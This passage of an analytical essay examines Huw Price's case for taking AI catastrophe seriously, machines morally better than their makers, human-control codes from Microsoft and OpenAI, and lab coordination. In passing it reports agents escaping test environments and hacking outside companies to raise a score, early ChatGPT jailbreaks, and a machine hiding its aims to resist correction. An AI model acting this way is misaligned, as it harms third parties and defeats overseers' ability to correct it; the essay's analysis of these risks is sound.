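Price first answered Nature jointly with Matthew Connelly, the historian who then directed CSER. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) urged the journal to reconsider. Nature published a letter from them that October, according to a preprint of *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023). The final version of that paper, published in *Royal Society Open Science*, gives the argument in full (Price, 2024). Price's rule is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan for this as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

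The reasoning comes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who holds that people are responsible for considering the consequences of their errors. An emergency room tests many healthy people with chest pain because sending home one patient with a heart attack is much worse. A criminal court does the reverse and lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case, the worse error determines which side has to prove its claim. With AI, the worse error is a false negative, dismissing a danger that turns out to be real. Price concludes that anyone who wants to set the danger aside needs an exceptionally strong case. He says that Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to rule the danger out, but he doesn't take a side on whether it is real.

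Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the elastic seals in its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had predicted such a failure six months earlier, and on the eve of the launch they argued for a delay. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the official inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

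Price admits that the comparison with the Challenger disaster is imperfect, since Boisjoly's team had designed the part they warned about and "AGI is not launching tomorrow". Another difference is that the engineers had identified a specific fault, and the remedy was to wait for a warmer day. Those who warn about superintelligence disagree about how it would go wrong, and nobody knows how long a delay would be enough. The disaster is therefore weaker evidence for heeding general warnings than for listening to engineers who have found a fault.

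Price uses commercial aviation to estimate an acceptable level of risk. He assumes 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per 12 million flights, which he rounds to 1 in 10 million. He offers this as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Even a sceptic who was 99.99% sure that AI would not destroy humanity would be allowing a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would, which is a thousand times Price's limit.

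Price's comparison with airlines leaves unclear what the risk limit would apply to in AI development. Airlines take their risk one flight at a time, and a crash leaves everyone on the other flights alive. AI development has no obvious equivalent of a flight, so the limit could apply to each new model, each year or the whole transition. If it applied to each model, and the risks were independent, a thousand models would together carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000. The comparison is enough to show that the acceptable risk is very low, which is all Price needs, but a regulator couldn't use it to decide when a particular system is safe enough.

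### Where the rule leads

Price's rule leaves out the cost of the precaution, as a simple formula (not his) shows. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss of L, and a precaution that would certainly prevent it costs C. The precaution is worth taking, on average, when p × L is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/L. The probability needed to justify the precaution therefore falls as the disaster gets worse, as Price says, but rises with the precaution's cost. A research centre costs little, so even a remote danger to eight billion people can justify one. Halting a technology that might cure diseases costs far more, so the same small probability may not justify it.

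Richards and colleagues compare the concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists. If a loss is infinite, any chance of it outweighs every ordinary concern. They note that people spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes, although one could end civilisation. But this example supports Price's case fairly well, since astronomers do watch for asteroids and doing so costs little.

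Price answers the charge by saying that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction, which is 500,000 times Price's limit. But anyone who accepts a figure of 5% doesn't need such a low limit, because people take precautions against much smaller disasters at those odds. The rule matters most to those who think the chance is tiny, and for them the objection about remote dangers still stands.

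Price applies the rule to cold fusion, the claim by two chemists in 1989 that they had produced nuclear energy in a simple laboratory experiment. Most scientists soon dismissed it. In his memoir of unpopular causes, Price argues that the world needs alternatives to fossil fuels so badly that even an unlikely source is worth re-examining. Google was already funding a new investigation when he first wrote publicly on the subject. The results were mainly negative, but a US government agency later put $10 million into further work. A critic could take this as proof that the rule would justify investigating almost any claim, though a defender could answer that $10 million is not much to spend on checking a possible energy source.

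Price's cold fusion example also extends the rule to missing a great benefit, which he counts as a kind of disaster. People who want AI to develop faster could then use the rule too, by arguing that delay might deprive humanity of enormous benefits. Price can still reply that humanity may get a delayed benefit later but can't recover from extinction. But that reply depends on the mistake being permanent, and it has less force for the people who would die while waiting for a cure.

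In the same memoir, Price says he is much more confident that AI risk needs study than he is about what the study will find, and adds, "That's how risk works." The rule supports that position well, but it does not show how much study is enough or when to move from study to restrictions.

### What early preparation achieved

CSER's work gives some idea of what studying a danger can achieve. Its founders meant it to be what Price calls a "reputational counterweight" for neglected dangers. The University of Cambridge claims more specific effects in *Existential Risk*, a case study for the 2021 national assessment of British university research. CSER researchers proposed and helped to create a parliamentary group for future generations, and advised on a draft bill on the same subject. They made submissions to the European Commission before it published its white paper on AI. With Oxford's Future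 of Humanity Institute, they wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which suggested that researchers might need to assess risks before publishing some results. The university says that OpenAI followed this advice in early 2019 when it delayed publishing some of its work, and that CSER staff then helped the Partnership on AI, which Price had welcomed in 2016, to develop publication norms.

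Universities write such case studies to show their research in the best light, and much of the evidence here is testimony from people who worked with CSER. The testimony is still specific, and the parliamentary group's coordinator said that the group would not exist without CSER's research. The document records changes in attention, institutions and publishing habits, but nobody can say whether these reduced the chance of a catastrophe. The clearest effect on AI companies came from a report about hacking, propaganda and other misuse that was already possible or nearly so, which fits the advice to look only a few years ahead. Delaying publication also resembles the measures that Richards and colleagues fear, because it keeps outsiders from examining the work.

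### Near-term and long-term risk

In 2019, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh doubted that present harms and future catastrophes are separate subjects, though much of this argument assumes they are. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) explains how AI that damages politics and society now could leave people less able to deal with other threats to their survival. Price and Connelly give the example of algorithms that addict people to their devices and so contribute to a mental health crisis. Häggström wants to drop the label "long-term" because many experts think the decisive advances could come within years.

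Recent expert opinion is also divided, and the leading concerns include both misuse by people and the capabilities of AI systems themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists, who each chose the three kinds of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), while 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities in AI systems.

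The two subjects also share a technical problem. Häggström recalls that within two weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, users had learned to bypass its safeguards against racist slurs and instructions for making methamphetamine. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote at the time that the leading companies did not know how to control their AIs. People who wanted less racist AI and people who feared that AI would one day kill them should therefore join forces.

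Failures like these are small and correctable, so they do not support the claim that people have only one chance, but they do give researchers something to practise on. Richards and colleagues favour work on detecting manipulative behaviour that no engineer intended, because it would help soon as well as later. But methods that work on present systems might fail on a machine that hid its aims until it was strong enough to resist correction. Häggström finds that possibility especially frightening, and wrote in 2024 that it was becoming an obstacle to testing the safety of the most advanced models.

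## Which future to aim for, and who should decide

In 2016 Price argued that humanity needed to decide which future to aim for, as well as how to get there safely, but he did not propose one. Two years later, he and Karina Vold, another philosopher at CFI, argued that safety itself is a reason to aim for a future in which machines are morally better than the people who built them.

### Machines better than their makers

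Price and Vold (2018), in *Living with AI*, begin with the danger of asking for the wrong thing, like King Midas, whose wish turned his food to gold. The usual remedy is to give powerful machines goals that match human values. Price and Vold doubt that humans are a good model, because humans do terrible things to one another and to other creatures. A superintelligence that behaved as people do would magnify these faults. They conclude that, for safety's sake, the machines should be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman".

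Price and Vold worry most about tribalism, since people find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers. They warn that we might find ourselves at the mercy of another tribe's AI, and add that we couldn't trust our own AI either if we had taught it that some suffering doesn't matter. They don't explain why we couldn't trust our own, and the reason isn't obvious. A machine might keep to a fixed list of the people who count, as a loyal bodyguard does. Their argument works only if such a list is likely to change in ways its makers would regret.

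It also supports a modest conclusion better than an ambitious one. People often fail to meet their own standards, so a machine could be much safer than its makers just by meeting standards they already accept, without discovering anything new about morality. But Price and Vold also hope for such discoveries, because superintelligent machines would be better than people at finding "routes to the uplands". Intelligence may help in finding out what is right without providing any motivation to do it. The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar point about people in a 2025 interview, saying that anyone can easily learn how factory farms treat animals, but many choose not to because they don't care.

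Price and Vold see two obstacles to their hopeful picture. The first, which they call the getting started problem, is that people must tell machines what to look for, clearly enough to be confident of the result, even though they are confused about their own ideals and communities disagree. The second, the destination problem, is that people who defer to moral guides might sacrifice their own autonomy, which is an important part of being human.

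Price argues that both problems already arise on a small scale when a health service considers letting an AI allocate its resources. The AI might do so more fairly and efficiently than people can, but somebody has to specify its goals, and specifying them carelessly could build in discrimination. Suppose, to add our own example, that a hospital has one free intensive-care bed. Better software can't settle whether the machine should try to save as many years of life as possible, which will tend to favour a young patient, or put the sickest first, which may favour an old one.

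The destination problem appears once the machine works well, because senior doctors then lose some of their discretion. Letting them overrule the machine whenever they want would restore that discretion, but it would also let them bring back the favouritism that the hospital wanted to remove.

Price and Vold see some losses of freedom as progress, such as the end of the freedom to keep slaves or to put children to work in factories. Machines might similarly stop people from favouring their own tribes. But they worry about "ethical overlords" so skilful that nobody notices the restrictions, and ask whether people want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo".

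One difference between these cases is who makes the rules. People ended slavery and child labour through argument, politics and sometimes war, and could go on arguing about the resulting laws. The residents of the zoo would have no part in making the rules, and could not object to rules they never noticed. They could therefore lose something important even if every rule were good.

Price and Vold conclude that safety seems to require treating general intelligence and moral reasoning as "a package". If people give machines general intelligence, they will have to give them moral authority too, which would mean "a radical end to human exceptionalism". Price and Vold present this as a reason to think now about which future to aim for, and they leave open whether anyone should want this one.

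### Who has the final say

Microsoft took nearly the opposite view in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026. The code starts from the premise that "people matter more than AI" (quoted in Reece, 2026). In a blog post, Reece welcomes it as a rejection of the idea that AI could one day be humanity's peer. The code's single overriding objective is that humans keep meaningful control, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train its models, and planned to apply a revised version from 2027.

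*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes the code's main rules. Some prohibitions, such as those on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, hold whatever a user or operator wants. The models must not resist when authorised people correct them or shut them down. They must also keep to the goals their operators set, make their reasoning visible and ensure that any AI systems they delegate work to will accept shutdown too. A model that breaks the code has failed, even if it completes its task. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) links this last rule to the worry that AI can take dangerous steps to finish a job.

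Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. They argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They want AI companies to agree on limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

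Price and Vold treat a machine's good character as the main condition of safety, but Altman and Brockman argue that it isn't enough. Even if developers align AI perfectly with human values, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They are prepared to do without the most powerful machines. This is a change from 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence, because it would need something like a global surveillance regime. The new statement does not remove that difficulty.

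The premise that people matter more than AI doesn't settle who should decide, because a machine with no interests of its own might still be the best judge of who needs a hospital bed. Both sides want machines to behave well. Microsoft's prohibitions require a model to refuse a user who insists on help with a cyberattack, which gives the model a little authority over that user, although Microsoft chose the rule. The two sides disagree about what should happen when a machine and the people authorised to control it differ over what is right. Under Microsoft's code the people prevail, but if machines have moral authority in any strong sense, the machine must sometimes prevail. Price and Vold don't say whether people could still switch it off.

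Human control leaves in place the danger that Price and Vold started from. The authorised people will belong to some tribe, and a machine that never resists correction won't resist when they are cruel. If machines have authority instead, a mistake made at the start could become permanent, because a machine convinced of its own goodness has a reason to reject correction. People have often removed bad rulers, which is an argument for leaving the final say with people while nobody can verify a machine's values. But a ruler with an obedient superintelligence might be just as hard to remove as the machine.

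Control also has a getting started problem, because developers still have to build machines that accept it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). This resembles the Midas story, since the agents pursued their goal by means that nobody wanted. Obedience is probably an easier target than goodness, because people need to agree only on who may give the orders, but developers had not reliably achieved it by then.

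MacAskill suggests a position between the two. An AI could have a moral character and object to, or even refuse, a request that was legal but wrong, while staying within the law and accepting correction. He compares it to a citizen with strong political convictions who will not lie or break the law to advance them. Such an AI would be the guide that Price and Vold hope for without being a gatekeeper. But this would not fully solve the destination problem, because an adviser much cleverer than the people it advised could steer them without giving an order, and they might not notice those fences either.

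### How much of the map people have drawn

The moral philosopher MacAskill's main complaint in 2025 was that companies were trying to build AGI without any picture of a good society in which people live alongside trillions of more capable AI systems. He admitted that he had no such picture either. The most common idea is that AI systems will be servants who do whatever people want. He finds this unattractive if the systems have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. But if they were given political rights, they could outvote people. A trillion systems with a hundredth of a vote each would have 10 billion votes, more than there are people.

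The complaint is slightly too strong, because people have described many such societies. The physicist Max Tegmark, another founder of the Future of Life Institute, set out twelve possible outcomes in *Life 3.0* (2017), a year after Price's essay. In one, a "benevolent dictator" AI runs society under strict rules that most people accept. In another, a "protector god" looks after people but hides so well that many doubt it exists. Tegmark also imagines an "enslaved god", a superintelligence that people confine and use to produce wealth and technology, for good or ill. The protector god is much like the keeper of Price and Vold's zoo, and the enslaved god shows how human control can go wrong if the wrong people have it. Tegmark compares the outcomes by whether people would be safe, happy and in charge, among other things. He finds drawbacks even in the pleasant ones and does not tell readers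 which to choose.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offered a more hopeful picture in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, and described how this might reduce disease and poverty. He was much less definite about how people would live once machines could do nearly all their work. He expected the present economic system to stop making sense eventually, and said society would need to discuss what should replace it.

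Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* proposes systems that work on particular problems, often in a single field, and have limited autonomy. Such systems might avoid the destination problem, since a machine that only designs drugs would not have to govern anyone. But the proposal leaves open who would own the machines or share in what they produced. It also depends on people choosing limited systems when more general ones might be more profitable.

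People have described more possible futures since 2016, but they have said little about how to reach them and don't agree on which to aim for. Price's fleet metaphor may also suggest the wrong kind of plan, because a society, unlike a fleet, can try to keep several courses open. MacAskill fears that early choices could become permanent, because an AI can preserve a set of values indefinitely. Dictators die and their followers drift from the original ideas, but people could copy an AI and restore it if its goals changed. He suggests, among other things, that the first laws on the treatment of AI systems expire after two decades, so that people would have to start again. People could agree to that without knowing which future is best, but a legislature would still have to pass the laws.

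### Who could steer

Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The Decoder reported in 2023 that they and Sutskever wanted people to decide the limits and goals of such systems democratically. They have not said how people would make these decisions. According to Constantin, they do not set the first limit in their 2026 statement, or say who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen if one didn't.

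Polls give some idea of what the public would choose. The Center for AI Safety reports that in one poll, released in 2025 with an open letter on superintelligence, about two in three American adults thought nobody should create it, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. Critics objected that the letter gave no details on how to carry out a moratorium. The poll covered only one country, and Price had said the issue was too large for any single nation, company or institution.

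In 2016, Price could welcome cooperation through the Partnership on AI. Its five founders were all American companies, and members could ignore its recommendations. OpenAI was less than a year old, and Anthropic did not exist. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More signed later. They wanted mechanisms ready for later use, as Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and were not yet asking for a slowdown.

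The signatories' reason supports Price's claim. They write that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company then does better by racing, whether the other races (1 instead of 0) or slows down (4 instead of 3), so both race and gain only 1. Price was right that people have a common interest in a good outcome, but in this situation that interest isn't enough to make them cooperate.

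The companies' own statements suggest a more hopeful version of the game. If they believe that winning the race could deprive humanity of its future, winning alone should be worth less than 4 to them. If it is worth 2, a company does better by slowing down whenever it expects its rival to do the same. It would then need a reliable way to check on the rival, but perhaps no penalties. In a true prisoner's dilemma, checking changes nothing unless somebody can also punish a company that races.

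Some companies have slowed down on their own, though not for long. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and described the competitive disadvantage as real. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. He also called for a "speed limit" on AI development, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). These sacrifices are modest, but a simple prisoner's dilemma would predict none. The companies had also faced criticism from their own staff. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving and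 accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

Amodei wants laws that would apply to all the leading American companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a government power to block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Lazar and colleagues had raised a similar suspicion about the executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. This suspicion is a good reason to have outsiders write the rules, since a leading company may benefit from a law that slows everyone, but it doesn't show that the rules are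 unnecessary.

The US government, acting alone, has already restrained AI companies. In 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Fortune (2026) reported that the government was doing this "with few rules or transparency". So one nation can do more than Price's remark suggests, at least to companies on its own territory, but it may fear that restraining only those companies will help its rivals.

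International agreements have been weaker. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta (formerly Facebook), which had both helped to found the Partnership ten years earlier.

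The European Union comes closest to the binding cooperation that Price's argument seems to require. Its AI Act is law in 27 countries and obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act does not set a pace for AI development, and it covers American and Chinese companies only in their dealings with Europe.

An agreement between the United States and China would matter more, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed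 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement after the talks included this. Both governments can endorse human control because each expects to control its own machines. Neither has yet accepted a limit that the other could check.
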